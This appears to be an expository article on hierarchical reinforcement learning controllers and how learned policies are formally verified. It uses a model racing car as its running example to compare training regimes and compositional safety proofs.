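# Hierarchical reinforcement learning controllers and the verification of learned policies

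## What a hierarchical controller is and what it means to verify one

A hierarchical reinforcement learning controller has two levels. A high-level planner decides which of several low-level controllers runs next, and that low-level controller issues the actions, such as steering commands. Engineers split controllers this way mainly because long tasks are hard to learn in one piece. The split may also let them prove the controller's safety in parts.

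Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the learner to increase the total reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a policy, or controller, which is a function from observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. A flat controller is a single network that does the whole task with no planner above it.

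The example throughout is a simulated F1/10, a model-scale autonomous racing car. It comes from *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021). Four numbers describe the car's state: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The throttle is constant, with a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, so the controller sets only the angle of the front wheels, which it does ten times a second. Its input is 21 distances from a laser range finder (LiDAR), each capped at 5 metres. It does not receive the car's position. The tracks are 1.5 metres wide and consist of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

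The design calls for one low-level controller for each kind of segment, but Ivanov and colleagues trained only two networks, one for each kind of right turn. They mirrored these for the left turns and reused the one for the gentler turn on the straights. Each network has two layers of 64 neurons. The planner is another group of small networks. One classifies the laser readings by kind of segment, and the others detect when the car has left a segment. The planner does little planning, since the track dictates the order of the segments. It can also misclassify a segment, and any proof has to allow for this. When the corner of a sharp turn lies beyond the range of the laser, the readings match those of a straight, and the wrong controller runs for a while.

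Each subtask has an entry region, the set of states from which it may begin, and an exit region, the set in which it must end. For a turn, these are boxes of positions, headings and speeds at the two ends of the segment. A low-level controller fulfils its contract if it brings the car safely from anywhere in the entry region to the exit region. Reinforcement learning has a closely related notion called an option, which consists of a low-level controller, the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops.

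### Verifying a loop

To verify a controller is to prove that it has a stated property in every case within a stated range. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier later applied to the racing car, distinguishes two verification problems. The first is to prove that the network's outputs satisfy some condition whenever its inputs stay within given limits, for example that it never steers straight on when a wall is close ahead. The second concerns the closed loop, meaning the network together with the physical system it drives, and is to prove that every state the system reaches satisfies the condition, from every allowed start and at every later time. A proof of the first kind does not establish the second, because a policy can pass a check on each decision and still crash as small deviations add up over many decisions.

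The most direct method of closed-loop verification simulates a whole set of cars at once:

1. Fix a set of starting states, for instance every offset within 5 cm of the centre line.
2. Compute bounds that contain every output the network can give for inputs from that set.
3. Propagate the set, with those outputs, through the equations of motion for one control period.
4. Take the resulting set as the new starting set and repeat until the end of the time horizon.
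5. At each step, check for overlap with the unsafe set, here the states in which the car touches a wall.

The exact reachable set can almost never be computed, so verifiers compute a larger set that contains it. If this larger set never overlaps the unsafe set, the controller is safe for that horizon. If at some moment it lies entirely inside the unsafe set, the controller is unsafe. A partial overlap is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach the overlapping states.

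### Why the computed set grows

How fast the surplus grows depends on the number of steps and on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a network π, it is the smallest number L such that |π(a) − π(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all inputs a and b, so moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most L units.

A simplified car might have only one state, its sideways offset e from the centre line, and a controller π that directly sets its sideways speed. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the next offset is e + 0.1·π(e). If the network has learned to steer back in proportion to the offset, so that π(e) = −L·e, the offset shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.1L at each step and the car is safe.

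A crude verifier bounds the network's output first and then adds it to the offset. If the offsets lie within ±r, the outputs lie within ±L·r, and the next set has half-width r + 0.1·L·r. This calculation doesn't use the fact that an offset to the right always comes with steering to the left. After k steps the half-width is (1 + 0.1L)^k times the original. The table starts from a half-width of 5 cm and counts the wall as reached at 60 cm, because Ivanov and colleagues require the car's centre to stay 15 cm away from the wall.

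| L | Real half-width after 10 steps | Computed half-width after 10 steps | Computed half-width after 20 steps | Step at which the computed set reaches the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 cm | 13 cm | 34 cm | 27 |
| 2 | 0.5 cm | 31 cm | 192 cm | 14 |
| 5 | 0.005 cm | 288 cm | 166 m | 7 |

The controller with L = 5 is the best of the three at returning to the centre, but this verifier fails on it first. The problem remains even when the starting point is known exactly. If the bounds on the network add an error ε at each step, that error grows by the same factor and reaches ε·((1 + 0.1L)^k − 1)/(0.1L) after k steps. With L = 2 and an error of one millimetre per step, the total is almost 19 cm after two seconds.

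Real verifiers slow this growth by tracking how the action depends on the state, but they track it only approximately, so they don't stop it. Ivanov and colleagues encountered this growth on the 120-degree turns, where the car must steer hard and the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input amplifies the approximation error. The common remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and verify each one separately. Splitting each of d state variables into n parts makes n^d pieces, so the amount of computation increases quickly.

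### Invariants and certificates

Alternatively, a verifier can avoid unrolling time by using an invariant, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave. The verifier needs to check only a single step, because if a car inside the set is always still inside at the next step, it stays inside forever.

In the toy example with L = 2, the offsets within ±5 cm form an invariant, but the crude bound fails to show this because it gives ±6 cm after one step. The check succeeds if the verifier cuts the interval into ten pieces of 1 cm each. From an offset between 4 and 5 cm, for example, the controller steers back at 8 to 10 cm per second, and the car ends the step between 3 and 4.2 cm. The ten one-step checks prove that a car starting within ±5 cm stays within that range after every step, which unrolling any number of steps could not prove.

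A certificate expresses the same kind of argument as a function of the state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step, which implies that the system approaches the goal. In the toy example, the squared offset is a Lyapunov function. A barrier function has one sign on the starting states and the opposite sign on the unsafe states, and its checked properties rule out any trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one.

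Such a set or function is hard to find. Ivanov and colleagues consider the search potentially intractable for systems with many state variables and large networks. In their own proof for the racing car, they compromise by unrolling time within a segment and using invariants only where segments meet. Researchers often train the certificate as a second neural network, which then needs verifying too. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such methods "shift rather than eliminate" the burden.

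### Proofs, probabilities and tests

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by temporal scope, paradigm and strength of guarantee. Step-wise methods examine one decision at a time, while multi-step methods examine whole trajectories. Formal methods give results that cover the worst case, while probabilistic methods bound the chance of failure. As for guarantees, a sound method never reports a false property as true, and a complete method always returns an answer if it has enough time. Completeness can require a lot of computation, because deciding exactly whether a network can violate a property is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of exact solvers grows exponentially with the size of the network.

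Only three of the methods in their overview table are multi-step: one based on neural Lyapunov functions, one that monitors a barrier function while the system runs, and one based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. This somewhat undercounts multi-step methods. For instance, the table lists the tool NNV as step-wise, although it also verifies closed loops. Still, the table shows that most of the effort has gone into step-wise methods.

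Some newer methods compute the whole set of inputs on which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Computing this set exactly can be much slower than approximating it. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method in the survey's comparison took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.8 percent of the unsafe set in 12.8 seconds. A sampling-based method found 90.5 percent in 0.3 seconds, with a small error.

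Testing does not provide these guarantees. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification, the systematic search for an input that breaks the specification, as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification as a source of assurance. A failed search proves nothing about the cases it missed. Random testing can, however, support a probabilistic claim. If 1,000 simulated laps from randomly drawn starts all end safely, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a crash is below about 0.3 percent for starts drawn the same way. Even so, there could be a particular corner of the entry region from which the car always crashes.

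### What current verifiers can handle

Two annual competitions give a fair picture of what verification tools can do. One of them, VNN-COMP, covers networks on their own. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The problem sets include the sixteen-layer image classifier VGG-16 and a vision transformer, so networks far larger than the racing car's are at least within the scope of these tools. However, a typical problem covers only a small region around one input and a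 single pass through the network.

ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" without a ranking, has a category for verifying closed loops with neural network controllers, and the systems in it are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and twelve benchmarks, the same twelve as the year before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve. None has more than twelve state variables or a horizon longer than 40 seconds. The networks have, for example, five layers of 20 neurons, three layers of 64, two of 256, or one layer of 500. Even so, the tool NNV had to split the starting set of a single pendulum, which has two state variables, into 35 × 40 regions before it could prove the property.

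The standard tests also reveal little about how well verifiers cope with a learned planner that switches among controllers. Many of the controllers in the tests learned by imitating another controller, and only two, for spacecraft docking and robot navigation, are described as using reinforcement learning. The closest thing to a hierarchy is the aircraft system VerticalCAS, in which the previous advisory to the pilot determines which of nine networks computes the next one. Two of the tools, CORA and JuliaReach, had no built-in support for this arrangement in 2025, so their teams wrote special algorithms for it.

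### Unsafe and unproved

The 2025 results also show that "not verified" does not mean "unsafe". Four tools proved that the airplane controller is unsafe, and JuliaReach did so with a trajectory that breaks the specification within seven control periods. Simulated runs of the docking controller look fine, but none of the five tools proved the property for the full set of initial states. In CORA's analysis, the reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the property once its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

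A third controller, for a quadrotor, shows how much the result depends on the verification tool. With the same network and the same property, CORA completed the proof in 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for a starting set with each of its six intervals a hundred times narrower.

Verifiability is how readily a verifier proves or disproves a stated property of a trained controller. It is measured by the success rate, the time taken, the length of the horizon and the size of the starting set. A proof that a controller is unsafe counts as a success. Because verifiability always depends on the verifier, a fair comparison between a hierarchical and a flat controller has to use the same verifier, property and starting set. A better driving record does not show that a controller is easier to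 verify.

### The open question

The idea that hierarchy could help with proofs predates most of these tools. In *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning* (2013), Pathak, Pulina and colleagues argued that researchers should value hierarchical learning because it produces succinct policies, as well as because it scales to larger tasks. A machine can check a short policy over a few abstract states. For the humanoid robot iCub, they wrote the low-level motion controller by hand, so the robot learned over a discrete set of states and actions. The learned policy and this discrete world together form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Another tool lists the paths that lead there, and under mild assumptions, such as a chain without loops, these paths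 can guide repairs to the policy.

Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal works only if the top level is discrete. Cutting a continuous state space into very fine cells instead makes the number of states explode. The guarantee also covers the chain, not the robot, so it applies to the robot only to the extent that the low-level motions are faithful to the chain. The text is a one-page argument with no measurements. Pathak and colleagues suggest that other forms of hierarchical reinforcement learning might prove equally worthwhile, but do not develop the idea.

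Eight years later the suggestion was still untested. Ivanov and colleagues had proved a hierarchical controller safe, but they had divided the task by hand and trained each low-level controller separately instead of using a hierarchical learning algorithm. They noted that researchers who do use such algorithms do not typically verify the resulting controllers. Their own method of proof works regardless of how the controllers were produced, so they thought it worth investigating whether hierarchical reinforcement learning "leads to easier verifiability or an alternative compositional argument". The first possibility, that controllers from these algorithms take less effort to verify, is an empirical question. The second is that the structure the algorithms learn could support a different kind of proof.

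Some researchers hold that hierarchy makes proofs tractable, because it replaces one long proof with several short ones that fit together. Others hold that training decides what can be verified, because a verifier's success depends on properties of the network, such as its sensitivity to small changes in input, and training can shape these with or without a planner above the network. A third group would enforce safety while the controller runs, with a shield that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, so that the learned policy itself needs no proof.

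## How planners and low-level controllers are trained

Whether learned hierarchies are easier to verify depends first on what the learning algorithms produce. To combine smaller proofs into a larger one, a verifier needs low-level controllers that no longer change, a start region and an end region for each controller, and a rule for when one controller hands over to the next. Some algorithms supply all of this, while others supply very little.

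### Options and the planner's decision problem

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states where the option can start. π is the low-level controller, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and β is the stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

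In the usual arrangement, "call-and-return", the planner chooses an option and does not choose again until that option stops. On the racing track, an option for sharp turns could start anywhere at the beginning of a sharp turn, steer with the network for that turn, and stop with probability 1 at the end of the segment.

The planner therefore makes fewer decisions than the controller. It chooses option o in state s, then chooses again τ steps later in state s′. If the controller and the stopping rule depend only on the current state, the probability p(s′, τ | s, o) of stopping in s′ after τ steps depends only on s and o. The planner's problem is then a semi-Markov decision process, which differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in that the time between decisions varies.

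The value update follows from splitting the discounted reward at the moment the option stops. Let G = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·R_τ be the reward collected while the option runs, where γ is the discount factor. Everything after that moment arrives τ steps late, so it counts for γ^τ times as much. The value of choosing o in s and the best options afterwards is then

Q(s, o) = E[ G + γ^τ · max Q(s′, o′) ],

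where the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. The planner doesn't know the probabilities behind this average, so after each completed run it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it observed:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [ G + γ^τ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ].

This is ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with γ^τ in place of γ.

Suppose a car loses one point per step, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and the planner currently values the turning option at −5. The option runs for three steps and stops in a state where the best next option is worth −4. The discounted reward over those steps is G = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and the discounted value of the next option is 0.729 × (−4) = −2.92, so the target is −5.63. A single update covering all three steps moves the estimate halfway from −5 to the target, to −5.31. Klissarov and colleagues note that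 on longer tasks, hundreds of steps may reduce to a handful of decisions, and the convergence guarantees of standard algorithms still apply.

Those guarantees assume that the options stay the same and that the planner observes the full state. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of a planner that can't tell two states apart. The same action leads from one of them to state 3 and from the other to state 4, so its outcome depends on how the system got there, and the problem with the two states merged is no longer Markov. A planner whose only input is "right turn" has this problem whenever the next option's outcome depends on where the car is in the turn.

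### Joint training

In joint training, both levels learn at the same time from the task reward. The best-known algorithm is option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017. The designer chooses the number of options, and every option may start in any state. A training step goes as follows:

1. The current option's controller draws an action, which produces a reward and a next state s′.
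2. The algorithm updates its estimate of the action's value. The target is the reward plus γ times the value of arriving in s′, which is (1 − β(s′))·Q(s′, o) + β(s′)·V(s′). Here V(s′) is the value of letting the planner choose again.
3. The algorithm makes the controller more likely to take actions with high estimated values.
4. It compares Q(s′, o) with V(s′). If continuing is worth more than choosing again, it lowers the probability of stopping in s′, and if continuing is worth less, it raises it.
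5. If the option stops, the planner chooses the next one using the same value estimates.

In goal-setting methods, the planner, or "manager", gives a goal to a single low-level network, the "worker", as an extra input. The manager learns from the task reward, while the worker is rewarded for following the goal. In feudal networks, the goal is a direction in a learned representation of the state, and the worker's reward measures how closely the actual change in state matches that direction. In HIRO, the goal g is a desired change in the state itself, and the worker's reward is −‖s + g − s′‖, the negative distance between the target state s + g and the state reached, s′. If the goal is for a car to move one metre forward and it moves 0.8 metres forward and 0.1 to the side, the reward is −0.22. The manager sets a new goal after a fixed number of steps or once the worker has reached the old one.

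Joint training violates the assumption that options stay the same. In the numerical example, the planner learned a value of about −5.63 for the turning option. If further training makes the low-level controller take five steps to reach the same place, the correct target becomes −6.46, but the stored experience still gives −5.63. The low-level controller's training has changed the planner's decision problem, even though the car and the track are the same.

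Because the worker's behaviour changes during training, HIRO relabels the goals in its stored experience to fit the current worker, so that the manager can keep learning from old data. The changes stop once training ends and the networks are fixed. Any proof about a low-level controller made before then holds only until the controller's next update.

### How options collapse

Joint training can also cause a failure that remains after training ends. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that options can shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option can grow until it never stops and covers the whole task. Either result is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. The task reward does not favour options that last longer. Bacon and colleagues noticed the problem themselves and, according to Klissarov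 and colleagues, explained it by the fact that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trace the shrinking to the update of the stopping rule. If the planner always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that value, and Q(s′, o) can never exceed it. The update can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. They prove that when the stopping test and the planner use the same values, training moves toward a rule that stops every option at every step. When the planner explores but the stopping test does not, the stopping rule can block that exploration. In the worst case, the reward lost compared with the best policy then grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas it grows only logarithmically with options that always stop.

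Option-critic's main published result was that it does better with more options. Liu and Jing tested why in Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms that is a standard test for the method. When the options learned when to stop, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 963 with one option to 117 with eight. When every option was forced to stop after each action, it still fell from 963 to 122, so the options' duration explains almost none of the improvement.

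The cause lay in the low-level controllers. With the original settings, a single update raises the probability of an action that looks better by 0.008 from 25 percent to over 70 percent. A controller can therefore lock onto the first action that happens to look good and rarely try the others. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states, regardless of the number of options. Extra options served as spares, so the share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59 percent with one option to 4 percent with eight.

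Adding 10 percent random actions during training fixed the fault. A controller with one option then needed 36.5 steps, and one with eight options needed 85, so the best controller in this comparison was effectively flat. In versions with neural networks and continuous movement, restoring exploration also cut the number of steps with a single option from almost 1,000 to between 156 and 299, depending on the environment and the method of exploration. These results show that better performance with more options is poor evidence that an algorithm has found subtasks. All of the tasks share one small floor plan, so hierarchy may still be useful elsewhere.

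The usual remedy for shrinking options is a deliberation cost, a penalty for each stop. An option then stops only if switching gains more than the penalty. A penalty that is too low has little effect, and one that is too high keeps options running when they should stop. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) replace the fixed penalty with one that varies by state. It equals the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. They had to train this penalty towards its own target, because a learner that adjusts it to maximise reward sets it to zero. The table gives their results for Four Rooms with four options, averaged over ten training runs.

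| Penalty for stopping | Average option duration (steps) | Average path to the goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Based on duration | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Based on the value gap | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The value-gap penalty also helped when the task changed. In Pinball, where a ball has to roll past obstacles, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. The value-gap method then succeeded in 52 percent of the next ten episodes, compared with 18 percent for a fixed penalty and 15 percent for a duration-based penalty, although results varied widely between runs. Ammoura and colleagues did not compare their method with a single option that explores properly, so some of the gain in Four Rooms could come from working around the fault that Liu and Jing describe.

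For verification, the durations of the options matter more than the lengths of the paths. Options that last 27 steps would divide a long proof into far fewer pieces than options that last three, but in this experiment the longer options led to paths more than three times as long. Training for reward favoured the hierarchy with shorter options, which is less convenient to verify.

Another remedy, the termination critic, gives the stopping rule a different objective, which is to make the state where an option ends as predictable as possible by minimizing the entropy of the final states. Of these remedies, it comes closest to producing an exit region, because low entropy means the option usually ends in one of a few places. However, it does not limit where the option ends in rare cases, which a worst-case proof must also cover.

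Option-critic training produces fixed networks and a finite set of options, but little else that a verifier can use. Since every option may start anywhere, a contract would have to hold from every state, including one in which the car is about to hit the wall. The options have no stated exit region. The stopping rule is usually a sigmoid function, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1, so a worst-case proof must allow for both stopping and continuing at every step. If any of four options can take over at each of 20 steps, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible sequences. A verifier can merge many of them, but doing so makes its computed set larger.

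HIRO and feudal networks pose a different problem because the worker is one fixed network that behaves differently for each of infinitely many goals, and the verifier must also bound the output of a second network, the manager. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is easy to model. HIRO's goal resembles an exit region, but the reward only encourages the worker to get close to it, and nobody has stated how close it must get.

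### Bottom-up training

Bottom-up methods avoid the shifting problem by training the low-level controllers, usually called skills, before the planner. Once the skills are fixed, the planner's problem is a true semi-Markov decision process and the update above applies unchanged. The designer still has to decide what the skills should do when there is no task yet.

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", rewards skills for being distinguishable:

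1. Draw a skill z at random and run its controller for a fixed number of steps.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to predict z from the states visited.
3. Give the controller the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing it.
4. Repeat, then fix the skills and train a planner to choose among them for a particular task.

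With four equally likely skills, the reward is log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 for reaching a state from which the correct skill can be identified with 90 percent confidence, and zero for a state that all four are equally likely to have reached. The skills therefore learn to reach different states. Their effects can still be unpredictable, which makes them hard to combine. DADS, a related method, rewards a skill when a learned model that is given the skill predicts the next state much better than a model that isn't. A planner can later use the learned model to predict the effects of skills without further trial and error.

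Both methods let every skill start anywhere and usually stop it after a fixed time. A verifier therefore has fixed controllers and a trivial stopping rule, but no regions where a skill must start or end. It could compute an exit region by taking a set of starting states and finding the reachable set when the time runs out, but training does not make that set small or place it where another skill works well.

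Skill chaining does aim for this. It works backwards from the goal:

1. Train an option whose exit region is the goal.
2. Record where runs of this option succeed and fail, and fit a function that estimates the probability of success from each state.
3. Take the states where this probability exceeds a threshold as the exit region of a new option, and train that option.
4. Repeat until the task's starting state lies in the start set of some option.

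Each option is trained to end where the next one is likely to succeed. A chain of contracts has the same pattern, with each exit region inside the next entry region, but here the start sets are statistical estimates, and a network fitted to successes and failures can be wrong about any individual state. One version of the algorithm allows for this by leaving states with uncertain estimates out of each new exit region. The method trains options and planner in alternation, so it isn't purely bottom-up, and older options can keep changing after newer ones depend on them. A verifier would have to wait until the whole chain has stopped changing and then check every link. Skill chaining also needs demonstrations or a separate exploration method to find the goal in the first place.

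*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings of the game Minecraft and the similar game Craftax into skills, such as collecting wood, without using the player's actions or rewards. The researchers supply only the maximum number of skills. A compression algorithm then treats each skill as a symbol, replaces each repeated pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol, and deletes any symbol that it uses only once. In the resulting grammar, one symbol might stand for collecting wood and then building a workbench. The grammar is finite and readable, which suits a verifier, but it describes only what happened in the recordings and doesn't state the physical conditions under which a skill may begin. The method deliberately separates finding structure from acting, so someone still has to train a controller for each skill.

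Bottom-up training also has performance drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat controller, so it is useful mainly when many tasks reuse the same skills. A fixed set of skills can also exclude the best solution. For example, a robot with a skill for opening doors may fail to open one that sticks, because none of its skills includes the push and jiggle needed.

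### Specification-first training

In the third regime, people write down the subtasks before any training starts. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gives several reasons for starting from a formal specification. Writing a reward by hand for a long task is difficult, and a badly chosen reward lets the learner score well without doing the task. In addition, existing methods that train a single network on the whole specification need rapidly more data as the specification grows. Jothimurugan's algorithm DIRL converts a user's specification into a graph of regions. In one example with nine rooms, the start region is in one corner, three subgoal regions are in the other corners, and there is an obstacle to avoid. A typical method of this kind works as follows:

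1. State which regions the system must reach and which it must avoid.
2. Build a graph with a node for each region and an edge for each subtask that leads from one region to another.
3. For each edge, train a controller from starting states in the entry region, with a reward for reaching the exit region safely.
4. Estimate how often each controller succeeds.
5. Compute the path through the graph with the highest estimated chance of success.

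The planner here doesn't need a neural network, because an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can do the last step. Each controller also has a shorter task and gets its reward sooner.

The estimates in step 4 can mislead if the tests start from different states than the controller will face in use. Suppose a controller always succeeds from the left half of its entry region and always fails from the right half. Tests with evenly spread starting states give a success rate of 50 percent, but if the previous controller always delivers the car to the right half, the true rate is zero. This is another form of the merged-states problem of Vereecken and colleagues. Some methods therefore repeat the training to bring each subtask up to a required probability of success. A contract that holds for every state in the entry region doesn't have this problem, because it is valid wherever in that region the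 previous controller stops.

People can also specify the order of subtasks and leave part of the planning to learning. In a hierarchy of abstract machines, an older approach, the designer writes a program with gaps. The program might require a robot to pick up an object and then carry it to a door, but let the robot learn which object to pick up. Such a program is especially useful for verification because it rules out some sequences of controllers before the verifier examines them. MAXQ, another early framework, starts from a hierarchy of subtasks written by the designer and splits the value of choosing a subtask into the reward expected during the subtask and the reward expected after it.

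The racing car also belongs in this regime, since Ivanov and colleagues divided its task by hand. Jothimurugan, who co-wrote that work, concludes that compositional learning makes verification faster, again using a car on a segmented track as the test case. That conclusion concerns a structure specified by hand, so it doesn't carry over to option-critic, which supplies neither the segments nor the regions between them.

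A verifier thus starts with much more here: fixed controllers, stated entry and exit regions, a finite graph or program, and a rule that stops each controller when it enters its exit region. Each of these still needs checking. The regions are training targets, and a controller that reaches its exit region in 95 percent of tests does not fulfil a worst-case contract. The stopping rule is simple only if the controller can observe whether it has reached the region, which the racing car has to infer from its laser readings. Someone also has to supply a good decomposition, because a poor one can slow learning or rule out the best policy.

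The table sets out what each regime leaves for a verifier when training ends, with separate rows where methods in the same regime differ.

| Regime and method | Fixed controllers | Entry region | Exit region | Planner | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: option-critic | Yes, but only once both levels have finished | None, any state allowed | None | Learned choice among a finite set of options | Learned probability in every state |
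| Joint: HIRO, feudal networks | Yes, one network that also takes a goal as input | None, any state allowed | A goal without a stated tolerance | Learned network with continuous output | Fixed time or goal reached |
| Bottom-up: DIAYN, DADS | Yes, before planner training | None, any state allowed | None, but computable from a chosen starting set | Learned or computed later, discrete if the skills are finite | Usually a fixed time |
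| Bottom-up: skill chaining | Yes, once the whole chain has finished | Learned estimate | Goal or estimated start set of the next option | Learned choice among a finite set of options | Exit region reached or time limit |
| Bottom-up: grammar from recordings | No, they need separate training | None | None | Finite grammar that can guide a planner | None for a running controller |
| Specification-first | Yes, one for each subtask | Stated before training | Stated before training | Path through a graph, or a written program with learned choices | Exit region reached, checkable if the controller can observe it |

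## The view that hierarchy makes proofs tractable

In the strongest version of the view that hierarchy makes proofs tractable, specifying the subtasks before training keeps the computation needed for a proof from growing with the length of the task. A verifier that unrolls a whole task has to compute every step. With a hierarchy, it proves one contract for each kind of subtask, so the computation depends on the number of kinds. The guarantee is deterministic and covers every order in which the subtasks can follow one another.

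The toy car with a single state variable and L = 2 illustrates the saving. Suppose the car has to be within 5 cm of the centre line at a checkpoint every ten steps, or once a second. The crude verifier cuts this interval into ten 1 cm pieces. After ten steps, the computed sets for the outermost pieces reach 3.6 cm from the centre line, and the others end closer in. Ten short proofs therefore cover a drive of any length. The same verifier would need more than 500 trillion pieces to unroll 20 seconds in one go without the computed set reaching the wall.

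The toy controller, however, is a single network. The checkpoints reduce the work of verification, and a flat controller can have them if it happens to keep bringing the car back to some small region. The argument for hierarchy is that designers choose the checkpoints in advance and train each low-level controller to reach the next one.

### From one segment to every track

Ivanov and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They model the car and the track as a hybrid automaton, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. Each kind of segment is a mode, in which the car's position, heading and speed follow differential equations. When the car reaches the end of a segment, the automaton immediately switches modes. The switch leaves the car where it is and only changes the coordinates, so that position is measured from the start of the next segment.

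The automaton can switch from the end of any segment to the start of any kind of segment, so this one automaton represents all possible tracks. A proof about it must therefore hold whichever kind of segment comes next. With five kinds of segment, there are almost ten million possible tracks of ten segments.

The proof needs four conditions:

1. **Start:** every state in which the system may begin lies in the entry region of some mode.
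2. **Exit:** every state in an exit region is one where the automaton switches modes.
3. **Safe passage:** from every state in a mode's entry region, the controller brings the system to that mode's exit region in finite time. Every state on the way is safe, and the system does not reach a switching state any earlier.
4. **Hand-over:** every switch that is possible from an exit region leads into the entry region of some mode.

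Ivanov and colleagues call the start and exit conditions compatibility conditions, because they choose the regions so that both hold automatically. Safe passage and hand-over are verification conditions, which they have to check. The last part of safe passage prevents a car from crossing the end of the segment too far to one side, outside the exit region, and beginning the next segment from a state that no contract covers.

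Safety on any track follows by induction. The start condition puts the car in an entry region of its first segment. Whenever the car begins a segment in an entry region, safe passage takes it to the exit region without a crash, the exit condition ensures that the mode switches there, and hand-over puts it in the entry region of the next segment. The same argument proves that the car keeps completing segments, which rules out a controller that stays safe by getting stuck. The only other assumption is that the system cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time, which holds because the car has a top speed and every segment has some length.

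Checking hand-over takes little computation. The change of coordinates is linear and the regions are boxes, so it is enough to check that the corners of each exit region land inside the next entry region. Almost all the verification effort goes into safe passage. The verifier, Verisig, can prove only safety properties, so Ivanov and colleagues set a time limit and use it to prove that the car is in the exit region before the limit expires.

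### Inferring the regions from simulated runs

It is difficult to choose the regions by hand. If an entry region is too large, the car may crash from some part of it. If it is too small, the cars that leave the previous segment won't fit inside. Ivanov and colleagues therefore infer the regions from simulations of the trained controllers:

1. Start with the smallest boxes allowed. An entry region must at least contain the states in which the system may begin.
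2. Simulate the car from random states in the current boxes.
3. Record every starting state that leads to a crash, and for every other run record where the car ended up.
4. If a run starts inside one box and ends outside the box where it should end, enlarge the second box just enough to include the end point.
5. Repeat until the boxes agree with all the recorded runs. Give up if a box would have to include a state that leads to a crash, or would have to extend beyond its allowed limits.

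For a fixed set of runs, the procedure always stops, and it returns the smallest boxes consistent with those runs if any exist. However, enlarging an exit region also enlarges the entry regions that follow it, which adds new starting states and possibly new end points. The boxes stop growing only if the controllers steer cars from slightly different starting states back towards the same place. Because any segment can follow any other, all five kinds of segment end up with the same entry region.

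The result is only a guess based on finitely many simulated runs. A state between two simulated ones could still lead to a crash, so the verifier has to prove safe passage from every state in the box.

### The racing-car proof

Ivanov had earlier verified a racing car on one right turn, and the 2021 work extended the guarantee to any sequence of the five segments. The team trained the two steering networks with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Training each one took 200,000 simulated steps, or about 15 minutes. An appendix gives the networks 32 neurons per layer instead of 64. The car's laser scanner has 1,081 rays, but the model has only 21, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays.

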